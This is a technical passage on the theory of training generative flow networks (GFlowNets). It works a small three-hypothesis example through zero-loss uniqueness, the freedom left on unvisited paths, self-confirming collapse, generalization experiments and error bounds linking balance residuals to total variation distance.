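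The guarantee extends to the other losses. If detailed balance holds on every edge, multiplying the edge conditions along each complete path gives trajectory balance. Zero sub-trajectory loss also implies trajectory balance, because the complete path is one of the segments. Conversely, trajectory balance on every path implies detailed balance on every edge. A network trained with trajectory balance outputs no state flows, but Whitammer and colleagues note that at zero loss its two policies determine the same flow, so detailed balance holds if we define F(s) as Z times the probability of visiting s.

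### The assumptions

The proof needs a zero residual on every path, but training minimizes an average over paths drawn by the training sampler. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) states that if the sampler has full support, meaning that it gives every path a positive probability, the average squared residual is zero only when every residual is zero. The residual can take any value on a path that the sampler never draws.

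The network also needs enough capacity to represent a correct forward policy and a backward policy that matches it. Otherwise its lowest possible loss is above zero, and the theorem does not apply. Even with enough capacity, gradient descent on a neural network may not find a global minimum. Bengio and colleagues treat a trained GFlowNet as an approximate sampler because its capacity or training time is limited. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) describes such a network by its induced reward, the reward function that its current outputs imply. The induced reward equals the true reward for every object when the loss is zero on all trajectories.

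Finally, the reward must be positive and free of noise. Some papers add small constants to avoid taking the logarithm of a zero reward. Bengio and colleagues point out that if each query of R(x) returns a random value, the trajectory-balance loss in effect replaces log R(x) with its average. Suppose the reward of x3 is equally likely to be returned as 1 or 9. Its average is 5, but the average of its logarithm is log 3, so the network learns a reward of 3 and samples x3 with probability 3/6 instead of 5/8. The loss never reaches zero, but more training would not correct the error, because the network is already at the global minimum. This matters for inference whenever the likelihood is itself a random estimate.

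### What is unique and what is not

Zero loss does not determine the backward policy P_B, because the proof works for any choice of it. *Thompson sampling for improved exploration in GFlowNets* (2023) notes that for each P_B, exactly one forward policy and one Z make the residual zero on all trajectories. Changing P_B changes the flows and the forward policy, but not Z or the distribution over finished objects. Bengio's later safety argument for Scientist AI starts from the uniqueness of this distribution.

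In the example, the only free choice is P_B(a | x2), the share of x2's reward that arrives through a. The table compares three values.

| Quantity at zero loss | P_B(a \| x2) = 0.5 | P_B(a \| x2) = 0.9 | P_B(a \| x2) = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(a) | 2 | 2.8 | 1.33 |
| F(b) | 6 | 5.2 | 6.67 |
| Probability of start → a | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.167 |
| Probability of a → x2 | 0.5 | 0.643 | 0.25 |
| Probability of b → x2 | 0.167 | 0.038 | 0.25 |
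| Z | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Probabilities of x1, x2, x3 | 1/8, 2/8, 5/8 | 1/8, 2/8, 5/8 | 1/8, 2/8, 5/8 |

For instance, when P_B(a | x2) = 0.9, the policy reaches x2 through a with probability 0.35 × 0.643 = 0.225 and through b with probability 0.65 × 0.038 = 0.025, so the total is still 0.25.

Learning P_B can help when a network is too small to distinguish a from b and so has to step to x2 with the same probability from both. With the uniform backward policy, this network can never reach zero loss, because the two probabilities would have to be 0.5 and 0.167. If it also learns P_B, it can learn the value 1/6, which makes both probabilities 0.25, and sample the posterior exactly.

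Whitammer and colleagues saw something similar on large grids. When their networks learned both the forward and backward policies, they tended to make all their moves in one direction before moving in the other. With a fixed uniform P_B, the forward policy has to vary between positions in a complicated way. Whitammer and colleagues suggest that a network can represent a nearly constant choice between "continue" and "stop" more precisely than such a policy.

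The routes a trained network takes most often are therefore no evidence about the objects themselves. Two networks may have learned exactly the same posterior even if one nearly always builds x2 through a and the other nearly always builds it through b.

A complete set of edge flows does not determine how much flow follows each whole path. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a direct route and a detour both lead to the same middle state, where construction either stops or takes one more step. The direct route brings a flow of 2, of which 1 stops and 1 goes on. The detour brings 3, of which 1 stops and 2 go on, so the fraction that stops depends on the route taken. If the two streams are pooled so that 2/5 of each stops and 3/5 goes on, the flows on individual edges stay the same, and so do the probabilities of the finished objects.

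Bengio and colleagues call the pooled version Markovian because each step depends only on the current state. A standard GFlowNet can represent only Markovian flows, since its policy receives only the current state as input. This restriction loses nothing important, because every flow has exactly one Markovian counterpart with the same edge flows. Deleu works only with Markovian flows and cites this result as the reason.

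### State flow and the rules of probability

State flows have a simple meaning when each state has only one parent, as when strings are written from left to right. The graph is then a tree, and the backward probabilities are all 1, as Fawkes and Hartford note.

Removing the arrow a → x2 turns the example into a tree. The reward of x2 now arrives only through b, so F(a) = 1 and F(b) = 2 + 5 = 7. Each state flow is the total reward of the objects below that state. After division by Z = 8, state b corresponds to the event "the hypothesis is x2 or x3", and its probability is 7/8. The balance conditions then express two basic rules of probability:

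- **The sum rule.** The probability of b is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes: 7/8 = 2/8 + 5/8.
- **The product rule.** The probability of x3 is the probability of b times the probability of x3 given b: 5/8 = 7/8 × 5/7.

With the arrow a → x2 back in place and a uniform backward policy, F(a) is again 2, although the rewards reachable from a sum to 3. The probability that construction passes through a is F(a)/Z = 1/4, but the probability that the hypothesis is x1 or x2 is 3/8. Similarly, the policy picks x1 from a with probability 1/2, but the probability of x1 given "x1 or x2" is 1/3.

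No backward policy can make the flow at both a and b equal the total reward reachable from each. Every path passes through either a or b, so F(a) + F(b) is always 8, but the rewards reachable from the two states add up to 10 because x2 is counted twice.

When a node has several parents, the rules of probability still hold for paths. Bengio and colleagues define the conditional probability of one set of paths given another as a ratio of flows. For example, the flow along a→x2 divided by the total flow into x2 is the probability that a construction went through a, given that it produced x2. This is P_B(a | x2), which describes how the network builds x2 and does not depend on the posterior.

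### State-conditional flows

Many questions in inference are about partial hypotheses, such as the probability that one variable causes another, whatever the rest of the causal graph looks like. The answer is a marginal probability, which sums the probabilities of every way of completing the hypothesis. Ordinary state flows do not generally provide this sum, so Bengio and colleagues introduced state-conditional flows.

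The construction takes a state s as an anchor, keeps only the part of the graph reachable from s, and defines a separate flow F_s on that part. Construction now starts at s, and every object that it can reach receives its full reward, including any share that arrives by other routes in the original graph. Since the flow out of a starting state equals the total reward of the objects below it,

F_s(s) = Σ R(x) over all objects x reachable from s.

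Dividing F_s(s) by Z gives the marginal probability of s, and dividing R(x) by F_s(s) gives the conditional probability of x given s. With a as the anchor, the arrows to x1 and x2 carry flows of 1 and 2, so F_a(a) = 3. The marginal probability of a is 3/8, and the conditional probabilities of x1 and x2 are 1/3 and 2/3. With b as the anchor, F_b(b) = 7 and the marginal probability of b is 7/8. The two marginals sum to more than 1 because x2 belongs to both events.

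A single network can learn all these flows with any of the balance losses if it receives the anchor as an extra input. The task is larger, though, because the network must satisfy a new set of balance conditions for each anchor. The example graph has six edges, and the anchors a and b add two more conditions each. A large graph has as many possible anchors as states.

Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to distributions over several variables. A state is a set of variables with their values, and construction fills in one variable at a time, in any order. Suppose there are two yes/no variables, A and B, and each of the four combinations has a reward of 1. The marginal probability that A is yes is 2/4. But if both orders of construction are equally likely, the state "A is yes, B is open" receives only half of the reward of each of its two completions. Its ordinary flow is therefore 1, which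 would give a probability of 1/4. Its state-conditional flow is 2, which gives the correct probability.

Bengio and colleagues also propose sampling the missing variables by starting the forward policy from the partly filled state. The ordinary policy draws each completion in proportion to the part of its reward that flows through that state, so whether this works depends on P_B. If every order of filling in the variables is equally likely, the same fraction of each completion's reward flows through the state, and the samples are correct. In the running example, all of x1's reward passes through a but only half of x2's does, so a policy started at a draws the two equally often when it should draw x2 twice as often as x1.

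### Why answers to different queries agree

A conditional GFlowNet can represent many related distributions, such as the posterior after one observation and the posterior after two. Training fits each one separately, and no term in the loss compares them. They are still consistent at zero loss, because each is a marginal or conditional of the same joint distribution over hypotheses and data.

Suppose the likelihoods in the example, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.15, come from two observations that are independent given the hypothesis. The first has likelihoods 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 under x1, x2 and x3, and the second has likelihoods 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A network with zero loss on both queries gives probabilities of 3/11, 3/11 and 5/11 after the first observation, and 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8 after both. We can check that these answers agree by multiplying the first by the likelihoods of the second observation, which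 gives the proportions 0.3 to 0.6 to 1.5, and these normalize to 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8.

The state-conditional flows agree in the same way. The probability of x2 is 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/4 when computed through a, and 7/8 × 2/7 = 1/4 when computed through b.

Whitammer and colleagues derive another such relation by dividing one path's balance condition by another's, which cancels Z. For a route that goes backward from x2 to b and then forward to x3, the reward of x2 times the probabilities along the route must equal the reward of x3 times the probabilities along the reverse route. With the uniform backward policy, the two sides are 2 × 1/2 × 5/6 and 5 × 1 × 1/6, both equal to 5/6.

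Before the optimum, the network's outputs need not come from any single distribution. With the uniform forward policy, the best estimate of Z under on-policy training was about 5.98. Dividing the rewards by this estimate gives 0.17, 0.33 and 0.84 for the three hypotheses, which sum to 1.34. The estimate for x3 is therefore 0.84, although the policy samples x3 with probability 0.25. Bengio and colleagues warn that probabilities computed from learned flows may not sum exactly to 1, and that training may achieve coherence only asymptotically.

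Small errors can also grow when a calculation combines several outputs. Bengio and colleagues show how to compute the entropy of the posterior, a measure of its uncertainty, from two GFlowNets, one trained on the reward R and the other on −R log R. If F and F′ are their flows at the start state, the entropy is F′/F + log F. For the unscaled rewards 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the flows are 0.08 and 0.274, and the entropy is 0.90. If the second network overestimates its flow by 5 per cent, the result is 1.07, which is 19 per cent too high and close to 1.10, the maximum for three hypotheses.

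Even an untrained network has forward probabilities that sum to 1 at every state, so its samples always follow a proper distribution. If we answer every question by counting samples from one fixed policy, the answers obey the rules of probability even when the policy is badly wrong. For example, the uniform policy gives x1, x2 and x3 coherent probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Zero loss makes the policy sample each object with probability proportional to its reward, and makes the network's other outputs agree with the policy.

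### Coherent but wrong posteriors

Even at zero loss, the posterior is only as accurate as the prior and the likelihood. Suppose someone enters the likelihood of x3 as 0.03 instead of 0.15, so that the scaled rewards are 1, 2 and 1. The uniform policy with Z = 4 and uniform P_B now has zero residual on all four trajectories, since the forward side is 4 × 1/4 = 1 and each path's reward share on the backward side is also 1. Its probabilities for the three hypotheses are again 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. They obey every rule of probability and are the exact posterior for the mistaken likelihood, but they rank x2 above x3 when the data favour x3. Balance residuals can't reveal the mistake because they measure only how well the network matches the reward function it was given.

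A missing hypothesis has a similar effect. If the true hypothesis is a fourth one that no path in the graph reaches, the network gives it zero probability whatever the data are and divides all the probability among x1, x2 and x3.

Even when the prior and likelihood are right, a conditional probability is undefined if its condition has probability zero, because computing it would mean dividing by zero. Whitammer and colleagues therefore claim a unique forward policy only at states with nonzero flow. If x1 and x2 both had a reward of zero, F(a) would be zero and the balance conditions below a would hold for any forward policy there. The network would still output two probabilities that sum to 1 at a, but they would be arbitrary.

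The same happens to the whole posterior if every hypothesis gives an observation a likelihood of zero. All the rewards are then zero, and so is P(D), the denominator in Bayes' rule. Adding the same small constant to every reward would let training proceed, but the network would learn a uniform distribution over the hypotheses, regardless of the prior.

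## What stays undetermined on states never visited in training

The guarantee of correct sampling holds only if the residual is zero on every path, but training on a large graph visits only a small part of it. If the training sampler in the example never draws the path start → b → x3, the network can reach zero loss with the wrong posterior. The example is small enough to list every solution.

### One missing path

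With trajectory balance and the uniform backward policy, the backward side equals 1 on each of the three visited paths. It is the full reward of x1 on the first, and half the reward of x2 on each of the other two. Zero loss therefore requires

Z · P_F(τ) = 1 on each visited path.

Each visited path has probability 1/Z, and the three together have probability 3/Z. This cannot exceed 1, so Z must be at least 3. The rest of the probability goes to the fourth path:

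P(x3) = 1 − 3/Z

Every Z ≥ 3 gives a solution in which the forward policy moves from the start to b with probability (Z − 2)/Z and from b to x3 with probability (Z − 3)/(Z − 2).

| Z | Start → b | b → x3 | P(x1) | P(x2) | P(x3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 (correct) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

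In every row x2 is twice as probable as x1, so the loss enforces that ratio, but it does not determine Z or the probability of x3. Each row is the exact posterior if the reward of x3 is Z − 3. The true reward of x3 is 5, which a single query of the reward function would return, but training never includes that query.

Detailed balance leaves the same freedom, here in the state flow F(b). The edges a → x1 and a → x2 fix F(a) at 2. The edge b → x2 requires F(b) · P_F(x2 | b) = 1, which any F(b) of at least 1 can satisfy. The first two edges then give Z = 2 + F(b), and the remaining probability at b, 1 − 1/F(b), goes to x3. Sub-trajectory balance adds no constraint, because every segment of a visited path consists of visited edges. Flow matching includes the estimated flow on b → x3 when it compares inflow and outflow at b, but it never compares that flow with the reward of 5 because the sampler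 never reaches x3.

The starting values determine which solution training reaches. The row for Z = 4 is the uniform policy, a natural starting point. If Z starts at 1 and is updated much faster than the policy, as in the 2022 trajectory-balance experiments, it rises almost to 4 before the policy changes much. All three visited residuals are then close to zero, and training ends with x3 at about 1/4.

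In *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, Hu and colleagues prove that if every flow and policy value has its own parameter, the gradient is zero only where the loss on the sampled paths is zero. Gradient descent in the example therefore has no stationary point with a positive loss, but it can stop at any Z of at least 3. They also note that a parameter change with no effect on the sampled residuals can still change residuals elsewhere, so they treat coverage as a separate condition. Moving from one row of the table to another is one such change.

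The same reasoning applies to larger graphs. If the sampler draws every path to an object x, summing the balance conditions over those paths gives Z · π(x) = R(x), as in the proof for full support. Zero loss thus fixes the relative probabilities of all such objects. It also requires Z to be at least their total reward, but sets no upper limit on Z.

### Self-confirming collapse

On-policy training rules out every incorrect row of the table except the first. If the network gives x3 some probability, it will eventually sample x3, and the path to x3 then has to balance too. The forward side of that path is Z − 3 and the backward side is 5, so Z must be 8. In the first row, however, Z = 3 and the policy never goes to x3. The three paths it does take all balance, so the on-policy loss is exactly zero, and the policy never produces the only sample that could correct the error.

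A policy that can drop other paths as well has more ways to collapse. It can divide its probability among any nonempty set of the four paths in proportion to their backward sides, with Z equal to the sum of those sides. The on-policy loss is zero for each of the 15 possible sets, but only the full set gives the correct posterior. One of the 14 collapsed solutions always builds x1, with Z = 1. Another always builds x3, with Z = 5, so it returns the single best hypothesis but none of the posterior's uncertainty.

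Knowing the true Z would rule out all 14. With Z fixed at 8, a policy that splits its probability evenly among the three paths to x1 and x2 has a residual of log(8/3) = 0.98 on each of them, so the error shows up on the paths it still takes. *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (Krichel, Malkin and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that a low loss on the network's own samples implies a low loss on samples from the correct distribution, assuming a known Z and an upper limit on the loss. Z was known for the Rubik's Cube solver, but in Bayesian inference it is P(D), an intractable sum.

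A network with a softmax output layer can approach collapse but never reach it, because softmax gives every available step a positive probability. Suppose the network has Z = 3 and takes the path to x3 with probability one in a million. The policy formally has full support, so the uniqueness theorem applies, but a run of 100,000 further paths has about a 90 per cent chance of never including the one to x3. Drawing that path would give a residual of log(3 × 10⁻⁶ / 5) = −14.3 and a large update. The theorem depends on the sampler drawing that path, which may not happen before training ends.

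In the example, an untrained policy draws x3 a quarter of the time, so collapse is unlikely. Training on large problems starts much closer to collapse. In the task with 120-bit strings, a uniform policy draws a given target string with a probability below 10⁻³⁶. Training can find the targets only if near misses earn enough reward to guide the policy and the network generalizes from them.

### Unvisited paths to visited objects

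A sampler can visit every object and still leave the posterior undetermined, because balance conditions apply to paths. Suppose it draws x1 and x3 as usual but reaches x2 only through a. With the uniform backward policy, the backward sides of the three visited paths are 1, 1 and 5. They take up a probability of 7/Z, so Z is at least 7, and the remaining 1 − 7/Z goes to the unvisited path through b. Adding the two routes to x2 gives

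P(x2) = 1/Z + 1 − 7/Z = 1 − 6/Z.

This value is 1/7 at Z = 7, the correct 1/4 at Z = 8, and 0.94 at Z = 100. Training has queried all three rewards, which sum to 8, but no term in the loss sums them.

With a fixed backward policy, x2 keeps at least the probability of its visited path. A learned backward policy removes this minimum. If P_B assigns a share q of x2's reward to the visited path through a, that path has a backward side of 2q, and Z can fall to 6 + 2q. At q = 0.1, a forward policy that never steps from b to x2 has zero loss with Z = 6.2 and gives x1, x2 and x3 probabilities of 0.16, 0.03 and 0.81. The backward policy assigns the other 90 per cent of x2's reward to the path through b, which has zero probability under the forward policy. As q approaches zero, so does the probability of x2, even though the sampler keeps drawing x2 and training keeps receiving its reward of 2.

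When training has full support over paths, the choice of P_B affects only how probability is divided among the routes to each finished object. If training misses some paths, that choice can also affect the probabilities of the finished objects.

If the sampler never reaches b, even less is determined. With the uniform backward policy, the visited paths fix only the flow through a, at 2, and the policy at b can be anything. At Z = 8, for instance, a policy that always steps from b to x2 gives x1, x2 and x3 probabilities of 1/8, 7/8 and 0. Even the 1 to 2 ratio between x1 and x2 is no longer guaranteed, because the sampler never visits one of the paths to x2.

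### How shared parameters fill the gaps

Because states share the network's parameters, an update on a visited path also changes the outputs at states never visited in training. The trained network therefore assigns x3 a definite probability, even though the loss does not determine one. That probability comes from generalization, and its accuracy depends on how well the patterns the network learned hold in the unvisited region.

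Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, treat generalization to unvisited states as central to GFlowNet training. Generalization affects the final accuracy, and it also affects the course of training because the current policy chooses the next samples. If the network wrongly gives a region a low probability, the policy samples that region less often, and the mistake lasts longer.

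The form of the network's input and output influences how it generalizes. A standard policy network takes a state and outputs a probability for each action. Shen and colleagues warn that such a network tends to favor the same actions in similar states, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose the two actions in the example are "left" and "right", which lead to x1 and x2 from a, and to x2 and x3 from b. In training, the network learns to give each action probability 1/2 at a. If it does the same at b, zero loss on the visited paths requires Z = 4, and x3 gets a probability of 1/4.

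Shen and colleagues proposed a network that takes a state and one of its possible successors and outputs a relative flow for the step between them, so it can use features of the successor. Suppose such a network has learned that rewards double from x1 to x2, and its outputs continue the doubling to x3. The implied reward for x3 is then 4, which gives Z = 7 and a probability of 4/7, or 0.57, much closer to the correct 0.625. But both networks have zero loss on the visited paths, so the loss does not distinguish between them. If the reward of x3 were 1, the even choice would be exactly right instead.

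An explicit preference in the loss can also influence generalization. Do, Dinh and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generative Flow Networks with Path Regularization*, extended the trajectory-balance loss with a term that measures the distance between the forward policies at neighbouring states. They recommend minimizing this distance for generalization and maximizing it for exploration. The term is a prior assumption about the problem rather than a balance condition, and it can be wrong. It also competes with the balance loss, so it can shift probabilities on visited paths.

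In practice, networks have tended to generalize toward distributions that are too flat. Shen and colleagues tested biochemical tasks small enough to list every object, and found that the average reward of the samples was often still below its correct value after tens of thousands of training rounds. They also cite the 2021 molecule task, where the log of the sampling probability rose with the log of the reward at a slope of only 0.58. At that slope, a molecule with ten times the reward is sampled only about four times as often. Users may not notice the problem, since they usually don't know the correct average reward.

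### Experiments with hidden states

Researchers measure generalization directly by keeping part of a small graph out of training and comparing the network's exact probabilities there with the correct ones. Two early studies of this kind date from 2024.

Krichel and colleagues used square grids with nine high-reward regions. Each step either increases one coordinate by 1 or ends construction, which can happen at any position. They hid about three quarters of the positions, from 48 on an 8 × 8 grid to 675 on a 30 × 30 grid. They tracked the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, over the whole grid and averaged it over seven runs. Detailed balance generalized slightly better than trajectory balance. Krichel and colleagues suggest that learning state flows helps, but call this a hypothesis that needs harder tests. A version of detailed balance that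 also received rewards for unfinished objects did best, though such rewards are not usually available.

The paper does not make it entirely clear how much the networks had to infer. According to the main text, training left out every path that contains a hidden position, but according to a figure caption, paths were only barred from stopping at one. The caption's restriction is much weaker, because paths can still pass through hidden positions and train the policy there.

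Krichel and colleagues also tested whether networks could extend what they had learned to longer paths. When training included only objects of length 7 or less, the network reconstructed the missing high-reward regions in the right places. In a second test with a limit of 12, it did worse at positions with a coordinate of 14 or 15, far from the training data. The regular layout of the high-reward regions helps in both tests, as it did in the 2021 grid task.

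Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, built a more varied test from all 72,296 graphs with up to seven nodes, each node in one of two colours. The set is small enough to compute every sampling probability exactly. The easiest of the three reward functions, counting, depends only on the number of nodes of each colour. The second, neighbors, depends on how many nodes have an even number of neighbours of the other colour. The hardest, cliques, rewards groups of four fully connected nodes in which at least three share a colour. To hide 10 per cent of the graphs, they picked about 35 with at least six nodes and removed each one along with every graph that could be built from it. This test is harder than one that hides graphs at random, because whole branches are missing.

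Networks trained to copy the correct forward policy at the visible graphs reproduced the overall distribution well, sometimes better than a GFlowNet trained with access to every graph. Correct flows are therefore regular enough for a network to learn and extend to graphs it hasn't seen. Shuffling the rewards among the graphs made the correct policy harder to fit, but it was still easier to fit than random numbers, which supports this conclusion.

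Training the network to copy the correct policy gives it information that a balance loss would not. As Atanackovic and Bengio acknowledge, the flow through a visible graph includes the rewards of its hidden descendants. In the running example, training the network on F(b) = 6 would fix Z at 8 and the probability of x3 at 5/8, even if the sampler never drew x3.

Atanackovic and Bengio trained a second set of networks with balance losses on only the visible graphs. Each training path began at a randomly chosen visible graph and went backward to the initial state. They compared these networks with one trained directly to predict rewards, using rank correlation to measure how well each ranked the hidden graphs, where 1 means a perfect order.

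| Rank correlation on hidden graphs | Reward prediction | Trajectory balance | Sub-trajectory balance | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, all | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Neighbors, all | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Cliques, all | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Counting, top 100 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Neighbors, top 100 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Cliques, top 100 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

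The networks ranked the hidden graphs well overall, but were less reliable among the best ones. In the counting task, seven hidden graphs shared the highest reward. Reward prediction gave them an average rank of 3, counting from 0, which is the best possible, while trajectory balance gave them an average rank of 63.

A model can rank hypotheses well and still give them very wrong probabilities. In the running example, every Z above 5 puts the three hypotheses in the right order, but the probability of x3 ranges from 0.4 to almost 1, depending on Z. Atanackovic and Bengio make the same point about their own results, which don't show how much total probability the networks assigned to the hidden graphs.

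Other results from the study suggest that this total can be very inaccurate. In the neighbors and cliques tasks, some networks trained on paths from a fixed set of graphs failed to learn the correct distribution, even with no graphs hidden. Yet the reward implied by their outputs at each graph (the state flow times the probability of stopping there) was reasonably accurate, including at hidden graphs. The implied reward depends on the network's outputs at a single state, whereas a sampling probability depends on products of the policy's action probabilities along whole paths. A network can therefore estimate an unseen graph's reward fairly accurately and still sample that graph far too often or too rarely. On simpler grid and sequence tasks, networks trained the same way learned the correct distribution.

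The journal version (Atanackovic and Bengio, 2025) describes the sensitivity to off-policy training as surprising and somewhat at odds with existing knowledge. The on-policy networks in the 2024 paper could visit every graph, so the paper did not test the usual on-policy case with hidden states. A fair test would need a space large enough to leave many graphs unseen.

*Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest failure. The task is to build a set of six elements by adding one at a time. Each element has a fixed utility, and the reward is the exponential of the set's total utility. In training, the sampler could add any element except number 1. It could still reach 81.25 per cent of the possible sets with 32 elements, and 90.62 per cent with 64. The networks failed to learn the correct distribution in both cases, but succeeded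 with a standard sampler, which sometimes takes random steps and can add any element.

The percentages describe what the sampler could have drawn, but the networks trained on much less. Training lasted 1,500 epochs with batches of 128. If an epoch is one batch, the network saw 192,000 sets, at most 0.3 per cent of the roughly 75 million possible sets of six elements chosen from 64. Even the successful sampler therefore left nearly all the sets unvisited. Its network could generalize to them because its training data included every element and the total utility is a simple sum. The other network had no data on element 1, so it had no basis for estimating the reward of any set containing that element. Generalization depended on which part of the graph was missing from training, and the number of missing states was a poor guide to it.

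The same paper also gives evidence for generalization. Da Silva and colleagues trained networks on 30,000 independently drawn paths in each of four tasks, including building sets and designing sequences. They computed upper limits on the error over new paths from the same distribution. These limits hold with high probability and were low enough to be informative, which earlier work on GFlowNets had not achieved. They apply to unseen objects only if the sampler could have drawn them.

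The error measure has the same restriction because it uses only sampled objects. Within each small batch, it rescales the objects' probabilities to sum to 1, does the same for their rewards, and compares the two. If the sampler in the running example never draws x3, each batch contains only x1 and x2. Their probabilities are in the correct ratio of 1 to 2 at every Z of at least 3, so the measured error is zero whether the network gives x3 a probability of 0 or 0.97. Some newer training methods search for neglected regions. *Avoid What You Know*, for example, describes a second GFlowNet that looks for high-reward objects where the first has explored too little.

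## How a small average loss bounds the error when states are rarely visited

Training a real network never brings the loss exactly to zero. When the loss is small, the samples can still differ from the target distribution, and how much they can differ depends on whether the residual is small on every path or only on average over the paths that the training sampler draws.

### When every residual is small

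Suppose that no path in the graph has a residual larger than δ in size. Write Ẑ for the network's estimate of the normalizing constant and Z for the true total reward. On every path, the forward side, Ẑ · P_F(τ), is then within a factor of e^δ of the backward side, R(x) · P_B(τ | x). The sums from the zero-loss proof now give a bound:

1. Over all paths to x, the forward sides add up to Ẑ · π(x) and the backward sides to R(x). These two totals are also within a factor of e^δ of each other.
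2. Over all objects, the totals add up to Ẑ and Z, so the estimate is within a factor of e^δ of the truth.
3. The ratio of the sampled probability π(x) to its target R(x)/Z equals [Ẑ · π(x) / R(x)] · [Z / Ẑ]. Each bracket lies between e^(−δ) and e^δ, so π(x) is within a factor of e^(2δ) of its target.

For δ = 0.1, that factor is 1.22. In the example, a residual of +0.1 on the path to x1 and −0.1 on the other three gives x1 a probability of 0.149 instead of 0.125, which is too high by a factor of 1.19. A rarer object could come closer to 1.22, because its error would hardly affect Ẑ.

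Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, state the result as a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Every object has at least e^(−2δ) times its target probability, so the distance is at most 1 − e^(−2δ), or about 0.18 for δ = 0.1.

The converse fails, because a sampler with a small overall error can still have a large loss on one path. Lei and colleagues consider a network that samples correctly from a large tree in which one object has a negligible reward, and then raise that reward to match the others. With a million objects and an initial reward of one millionth, the total variation distance between the sampler and the new target is only about one in a million. But the squared residual on the path to that object is (log 10⁻⁶)², or about 191. A spike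 in the loss is therefore weak evidence that the sampler is wrong overall.

### How edge errors add up along a path

Detailed balance keeps the residual small on individual edges, but these residuals add up along a path. If each of a path's 100 edges has a residual of 0.05, the mean squared edge residual is only 0.0025, but the path's residual is 5 and its forward side is about 148 (e⁵) times its backward side.

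If every path had this same residual of 5, the policy would still be correct, and only the estimate of Z would be wrong. The policy becomes wrong when the residuals differ between paths. Suppose two equally good hypotheses each lie at the end of a chain of 100 edges, with a residual of +0.05 on each edge of one chain and −0.05 on each edge of the other. The network then samples them at odds of e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1.

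Lei and colleagues' bound for detailed balance and flow matching reflects this accumulation. If every local residual is at most δ and no path is longer than L, the total variation distance is at most 1 − e^(−2Lδ). For L = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.99995, which is almost uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. To lower the bound to 0.18 at the same path length, every local residual would have to be at most 0.001.

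If the 100 residuals of 0.05 had independent signs instead, their sum would typically be around 0.5, a factor of 1.65. It is an open question which case is closer to practice. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) uses both kinds of estimate. One theorem assumes that the error along a path grows with the square root of its length, while a separate proposition gives an upper bound on the squared error that grows exponentially with length.

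### Where in the graph an error does the most damage

Errors of the same size can also have different effects at different places in the graph. da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, start with a correct network, add an excess flow δ to one edge, and let the excess run on to the finished objects. If D is the set of objects reachable through that edge, and F is the original flow through the start, the total variation distance lies between

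δ/(F + δ) · (1 − the total target probability of D) and δ/(F + δ) · (1 − the smallest target probability in D).

The upper limit applies when all the excess is on the least probable object in D, and the lower limit when it is spread over D roughly in proportion to the target.

In the example, an excess of 2 gives a distance between 0.125 and 0.175 if it is on the edge into a, and between 0.025 and 0.15 if it is on the edge into b. If the policies at a and b stay as they were, the actual distances are 0.125 and 0.042, respectively. The excess causes a smaller error at b because b already leads to 7/8 of the posterior.

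For trees with equal rewards, da Silva and colleagues conclude that imbalances near the start can do more damage than those near the finished objects. This depends on what we hold constant. A residual measures proportional error, such as a doubling of the flow on an edge. In a tree of ten successive two-way choices, which ends in 1,024 equally good objects, doubling the flow on one of the first two edges raises the probability of that half of the tree from 1/2 to 2/3, a distance of 0.17. Doubling the flow on one of the last edges produces a distance of only 0.001. A given residual therefore does more harm near the start, where edges carry more flow.

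If the excess flow is instead fixed at a tenth of the total, the distance is 0.091 when the excess is on a last edge and between 0.045 and 0.091 when it is on a first edge. The distance can be smaller on a first edge because the excess can then spread over several objects, whereas on a last edge it all goes to one.

Da Silva and colleagues used their analysis to design a weighted detailed-balance loss, in which each edge's weight is one divided by the number of finished objects reachable through it. Training converged faster than with standard detailed balance on building sets and inferring evolutionary trees, and about as fast on sequences and grids. The weights, which they describe as heuristic, are meant to stop a few edges from dominating the loss. They give early edges less weight, although errors there can do more harm according to the analysis. Hu and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding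 the Training of GFlowNets*, point out that the analysis covers only one kind of disturbance to a correct network, so it cannot convert an arbitrary training loss into a bound on the error.

### A small average with a large error

A large graph has too many paths to check them all, so researchers average the loss over sampled paths during training. This average can be tiny even when the posterior is badly wrong.

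Suppose the network in the example has Ẑ = 3 and gives x3 a probability of 0.001 and each of the other three paths a probability of 0.333. The residual on each of those three is log 0.999, or −0.001. On the path to x3, the forward side is 0.003 and the backward side is 5, so the residual is −7.4 and its square is about 55. If the training sampler draws this path once in 10,000 times, it adds only 0.0055 to the mean squared residual, and the other paths add almost nothing.

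The mean squared residual is therefore 0.0055, but the network gives the three hypotheses probabilities of 0.333, 0.666 and 0.001 instead of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625, a total variation distance of 0.62. If the residual had an absolute value of 0.074 on every path, the mean squared residual would be the same, but the total variation distance would be at most 0.14.

Even a loss of 0.0055 would rarely appear in a training log. With 100 paths per batch, 99 per cent of batches would not include x3 and would have a loss of about one millionth.

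### The coverage factor

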